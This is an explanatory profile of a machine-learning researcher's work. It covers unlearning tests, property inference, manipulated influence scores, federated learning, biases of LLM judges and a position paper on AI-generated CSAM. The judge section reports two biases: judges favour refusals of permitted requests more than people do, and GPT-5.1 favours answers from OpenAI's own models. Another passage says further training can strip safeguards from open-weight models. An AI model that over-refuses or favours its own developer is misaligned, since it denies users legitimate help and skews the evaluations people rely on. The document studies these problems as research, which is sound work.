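A model can fail an unlearning test even if the unlearning worked. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues point out that some tests add substantial new information to the model. For example, a tester may train the model a little further to see whether the deleted knowledge comes back. If it does, the knowledge may have been in the model all along, or the extra training may have taught it again. They also found that results vary greatly from task to task, so current tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is.

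*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes models that appear to have forgotten something but return to their original behaviour after very little further training. It concludes that unlearning often suppresses information without erasing it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the further training contained, since it may have retaught the information. The deep unlearning benchmark avoids this problem because it involves no further training between unlearning and testing, but its results may be specific to family relationships.

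Another test, which needs no retraining, is to sample a model's answers repeatedly. Most evaluations make the model choose the most likely next word every time, so it always gives the same answer to a question. Ordinary chatbots pick at random among likely words, so their answers vary. In *Leak@k*, also at ICML 2026, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues sampled repeated answers from unlearned models and found that models treated with almost all existing methods still revealed the sensitive information. A model that reveals a deleted fact in 2% of its answers has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of revealing it at least once in 100 attempts.

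Someone who asks a company to delete their data can't run such tests on the original model and may want evidence that the company did anything. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call this missing property auditability. Their measure compares how likely the original and the unlearned model each find an answer. For every token (a word or part of a word) they take

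log *p*(original) − log *p*(unlearned)

and average it over the answer. If the company really changed what the model does with the requested data, this gap should be large for those data and close to zero for everything else.

The same gap can cause a privacy problem. If a model behaves oddly whenever someone asks about a particular person, an outsider can guess that the person's data were in the training set and that the person asked to have them deleted. Tiwary and colleagues scored eleven methods on forgetting, keeping other knowledge, resisting such guesses and auditability. None passed on all four, though negative preference optimization, for example, failed only on keeping other knowledge.

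Gradient ascent did best overall in the 2024 deep unlearning results, but in these tests it failed at forgetting, keeping other knowledge and auditability, and partly passed on resisting guesses. Wu, Yadav and their co-authors removed one fact at a time, while Tiwary and colleagues removed all information about 10% of the fictitious authors in a benchmark called TOFU. The contrast fits Feng and colleagues' point that results vary between tasks, and it means that an owner can't choose a method from a single benchmark.

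Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that can be added to any of the eleven methods. They first train the unlearned model further to widen the gap where it is too small. Then the original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts for which the gap is large, blocks the words in them and tries again. On the largest model they tested, average scores for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90.

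But this system keeps the original model, with the data the user asked to delete still in its weights, and filters its output. Whether that counts as deletion is open to dispute. The company also computes the audit score itself, so without something like a zero-knowledge proof, the user has to trust the company's result.

### Learning about a whole dataset

Unlearning deals with particular facts or people, but the owner of a training set may also want to keep its overall features confidential. Suppose a hospital trains a medical chatbot on its patients' conversations. Even if the chatbot never reveals anything about any individual patient, a competitor or insurer might use it to estimate how many of the hospital's patients have a certain disease. This is called property inference. Researchers had already demonstrated it on image classifiers and image generators, but it was unclear whether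 it would work on language models.

Pengrun Huang, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri built a benchmark called PropInfer for their NeurIPS paper *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025). It is based on ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. The task is to estimate what share of the conversations has some feature, such as a female patient or a particular type of diagnosis. The researchers trained models in two settings. In question-answering, the model learns only to produce the doctor's reply to a given question. In chat-completion, it also learns to produce the patient's words.

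They tried two approaches, and both succeeded on several language models. One counts how often the feature appears in text that the model generates. The other compares the model's word frequencies with those of models trained on datasets whose make-up is known. Counting worked well when the model had learned to produce the patient's side of the conversation, or when the feature also appeared in the doctor's replies, as a diagnosis does. Comparing word frequencies was more useful when the model had learned only the replies and the feature appeared mainly in the questions, as a patient's gender does.

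Many privacy methods hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset. They would not stop an outsider from estimating the share of patients with a disease, because removing one patient from thousands barely changes that share. The evidence comes from one collection of medical conversations, and an outsider has to know which feature to look for. Still, a company that has protected each customer's records can't assume it has also protected its business secrets.

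### Who gets credit for the data?

Influence-based attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to a model's behaviour. The usual technique, influence functions, estimates how the model would change if an example counted slightly more or less in training, without retraining the model for each one. Companies could use the scores to decide how much to pay the people who supply data, and researchers use them to find examples that make a model unfair.

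In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), which the AISTATS conference accepted for 2026, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri showed that a dishonest party can systematically change influence scores to make some suppliers' data look more valuable than it is. Whoever trains the model can gain from this if payment depends on the scores. They also showed that false scores can undermine attempts to make a model fairer.

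Their experiments used logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, on standard fairness datasets and on image features from a neural network. Influence functions are easier to compute and better understood for such models than for large neural networks, so the results don't show how easily someone could manipulate the scores of a language model. They do show that basing payments on the scores is unsafe if the person who computes them also controls the training and nobody checks it.

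## What does Yadav work on now, and what does Yadav say about AI safety?

After the PhD, Yadav moved to Carnegie Mellon University. Yadav's homepage, as saved in April 2026, lists Yadav as a postdoctoral researcher in the university's Machine Learning Department and a fellow at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science at UC Berkeley. The fellowship probably lasted one semester. In *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2026*, Kannan (2025) invited applications for only one programme that spring, on federated and collaborative learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data.

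Yadav's stated field is now post-training, the training a model gets after its initial general training, with a focus on safety, security and privacy. Yadav's homepage lists three current interests: reducing the harm AI systems do to society, making agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) safe enough for practical use, and making AI systems smarter. Most of the papers listed there are about reducing harm to society.

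### Measurement, mitigation and maintenance

In *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the 2025 statement about brittle methods, Yadav also set out a research plan and grouped the remedies under three words.

Measurement means finding out whether a method does what its designers claim, and under what conditions. Yadav's examples are the papers on manipulating influence scores and on flawed measures of bias in language models.

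Mitigation means replacing a method that fails. FairProof, for example, replaces an outside audit with a cryptographic proof. It won a best paper award at a 2024 workshop on privacy regulation.

Maintenance covers repairs after training or deployment, which Yadav compares to kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery. For example, a model may need repair if developers discover that its training set contains illegal images, as happened with the LAION image collection. The statement describes the deep unlearning benchmark, then unfinished, as maintenance.

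Yadav also wanted to make cryptography "a first-class citizen" of mainstream machine learning. In the statement, Yadav explains how cryptography could help with mitigation, especially against false explanations, but gives it no particular role in measurement or maintenance. Yadav has since co-written three papers at Carnegie Mellon, all with Virginia Smith as last author. None proposes a new cryptographic method, but one suggests why such methods can be hard to introduce.

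### Why hospitals and banks rarely train models together

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a server. The server combines the copies and sends the result back for another round. Technology companies use this on mobile phones. Hospitals or banks could also use it to learn from one another's records without handing them over. This is called cross-silo learning, and its adoption has been limited.

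To find out why, Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). They compared the answers with the 200 most cited papers on the subject, which are largely about reducing traffic between participants and the server and coping with differences between the participants' data. Few interviewees considered traffic a major problem. In one field, institutions had only dozens or low hundreds of records each, so they needed little computing power too.

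The interviewees were more concerned with privacy law, trust and who would benefit. The organisation with the least data often gains most from a shared model, which gives the one with the most data little reason to join. Partnerships therefore tend to form between organisations of similar size. Researchers have designed algorithms to estimate what each participant contributes, but the organisations in these projects don't actively consider using them and prefer to negotiate case by case. Many potential users had never heard of federated learning, and one developer couldn't get hospital IT departments to grant administrator access.

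Cryptography could in principle let organisations work together without trusting one another, and some interviewees hoped it eventually would. But those who discussed homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, thought it needed too much computing power to consider for training. Existing projects relied more on contracts and central coordinators.

Kuo and colleagues think researchers have carried over too many assumptions from mobile phones, where one large company controls the system and pays for the research. But ten of their 21 interviewees worked for platforms that supply the technology, and only four for organisations that own the data. The sample also probably leaves out people who considered federated learning and dropped it early. Highly cited papers tend to be several years old, so comparing them with interviews from 2025 may overstate the present gap.

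In the interviews, several researchers wanted a guarantee that an organisation could leave a partnership and have its contribution removed, which is close to Yadav's earlier research on unlearning. Removal would be easier if the partners trained separate models and merged them only once, because they could then subtract one model without starting again.

### What AI judges prefer

Developers often need to know which of two answers from a model is better. Asking people is slow and expensive, so many developers ask another language model to judge. These AI judges have known biases, such as favouring long answers, but researchers have mostly found them by testing for a bias they already suspected. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for biases that nobody had thought to test for.

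The researchers took 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared, leaving out questions with one correct answer. They then had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the answers in each pair. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, a small network that describes each one using only 4 of its 32 available features.

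GPT-5.1 then interpreted each feature by describing how the answers differed in the five pairs where the feature was strongest, for instance that one answer fulfilled a request and the other refused it. A smaller model tested each description on 100 further pairs. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed, compared with four for principal component analysis, an older technique.

Of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most favourable to refusals. Its preference for answers that fulfilled a sensitive request was about four percentage points weaker than people's. On requests for harmful or inappropriate content, the gap was about six points for both it and GPT-5.1. All three judges favoured answers with concrete structures and measurable steps, whereas people leaned towards answers that were flexible and accepted uncertainty. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's own models 12 points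 more often than people did.

These features account for only part of the judges' behaviour. Given one pair in which a judge chose the first answer and one in which it chose the second, a prediction based on the 32 features distinguishes them 61% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained directly on the judges' choices reach 81% to 84%, but at most six of their 32 features had a description that passed the test.

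The team also tested the method on Reddit threads about law and academic life, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 was less likely than Reddit users to favor advice to file a lawsuit or install surveillance equipment. It agreed with the users' preferences only about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 70% on the main dataset. Chance agreement would be about 50%. The low figure could reflect strongly opposed preferences or a labeling mistake, so the Reddit findings are less certain than the others.

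### Child safety, where standard tests are illegal

Yadav's most direct contribution to the debate on AI safety is a joint position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Eight researchers, five at Carnegie Mellon and three at the child-protection organisation Thorn, make the argument jointly, and Yadav is listed seventh.

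The group notes that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. The number of reports also depends on how hard companies look, so it doesn't measure the growth in abuse. But in a US survey, one in 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said that someone had made deepfake nude images of them.

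The central argument is that common safety methods require actions that the law rightly forbids for this material. Developers normally study examples of harmful material to remove it from a training set, and they test a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. In the United States, deliberately generating this material is a crime even for a safety test, and AI companies generally can't view it or train on it. They can obtain hashes, which are digital fingerprints that identify known files. Hotlines can legally hold the material but not generate it. Law enforcement agencies can legally do both, but may lack the money or expertise to assess AI models. Exposure can also traumatise the people doing this work, and offenders look for ways around safeguards.

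Kale and colleagues derive 15 open problems from these constraints. One is whether incomplete cleaning of training data is enough. Even without any illegal images, a model might combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. The researchers tested this with harmless features, training models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of people with glasses who weren't blonde. The models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses. Further tests suggested that removing most examples of a feature helps but may leave some ability to combine it with others. The models were small and the features simple, so the result shows that the concern is reasonable but not how much cleaning a commercial model would need.

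Another problem is how to assess a model without generating anything illegal. Developers test stand-in concepts or skip such tests. A stand-in is useful only if the model handles it the same way as the illegal content, which researchers can't easily check. Kale and colleagues call for methods that inspect a model without producing images, and for a legal way for vetted institutions to run secure evaluations.

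They consider openly released models the most urgent case, because most AI-generated abuse material comes from them. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further and undo its safeguards. Researchers have proposed models that resist harmful retraining, but building them often requires examples of the task they should resist. Approximate unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, gives only probabilistic assurances, but the group wants a strict guarantee that illegal images have no remaining effect.

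Public documentation is also limited. Kale and colleagues checked 14 popular image and video generators for model cards, which describe a model and its risks. Five had no card, and only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed child sexual abuse material. Companies may have safeguards they don't publish, so these findings show only what companies disclose. Fuller disclosure can also show offenders which models are poorly protected.

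The list also includes the misuse of AI agents, one of the interests on Yadav's homepage. The group had seen no sign that offenders were using agents to exploit children, but warned that agents able to build relationships could help with sexual extortion. Companies may want evidence of misuse, which is hard to gather, before they prioritize the problem.

### Objections to the child-safety argument

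One could object that child safety needs more consistent use of existing methods, not new ones, since filtering data, testing models and monitoring their use are also the standard responses to disinformation and extremist content. Kale and colleagues accept the similarity but argue that legal limits create extra obstacles. This is convincing for testing, because testing a model for such content in the usual way is a crime, but less so for watermarks, which have to survive tampering whatever a picture shows.

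The group favours work on several kinds of risk at once and argues that research on child safety could reduce harm immediately. Others might prefer to spend the effort on existential risks, or regard the child safety problem as unsolvable. The group also cites evidence against the suggestion that AI-generated abuse material is harmless. Offenders can use it to victimise real children again, and the volume of generated images makes it harder for police to find children who are being abused now.

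A third objection is that education, support for victims and better laws matter more than technical safeguards. Changing the law could also remove some of the barriers that make new methods necessary. Kale and colleagues reply that policy and technical work have to go together. Their proposals partly support the objection, since secure access for vetted institutions would make several of the 15 problems easier. They acknowledge that such access could lead to leaks or misuse without careful oversight, and that disclosure rules may produce vague statements unless regulators set clear standards. The analysis is mainly about images and US law, so it may not apply directly to chatbots or other countries.

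### Community work and public writing

Yadav organises events for the Trustworthy ML Initiative. Harvard's Hima Lakkaraju, one of its founders, says it aims to make the field easier to enter and to bring researchers and practitioners together. Yadav also helped organise a workshop at NeurIPS 2024 on interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. UC San Diego's computer science department gave Yadav an award for contributions to diversity in June 2024.

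Yadav's public posts are mostly about papers and academic life. In February 2025, Yadav asked researchers and users of explanation tools to fill in a survey on the state of the field. That June, Yadav introduced a blog essay on lessons from the PhD beyond writing papers and coping with harsh reviews. In a more personal post from January 2025, Yadav described valuing human-made work more as AI-generated content spreads, and still preferring paintings by people for the walls at home. Yadav has made no known public statement on extinction risk, AI timelines or a pause in development.
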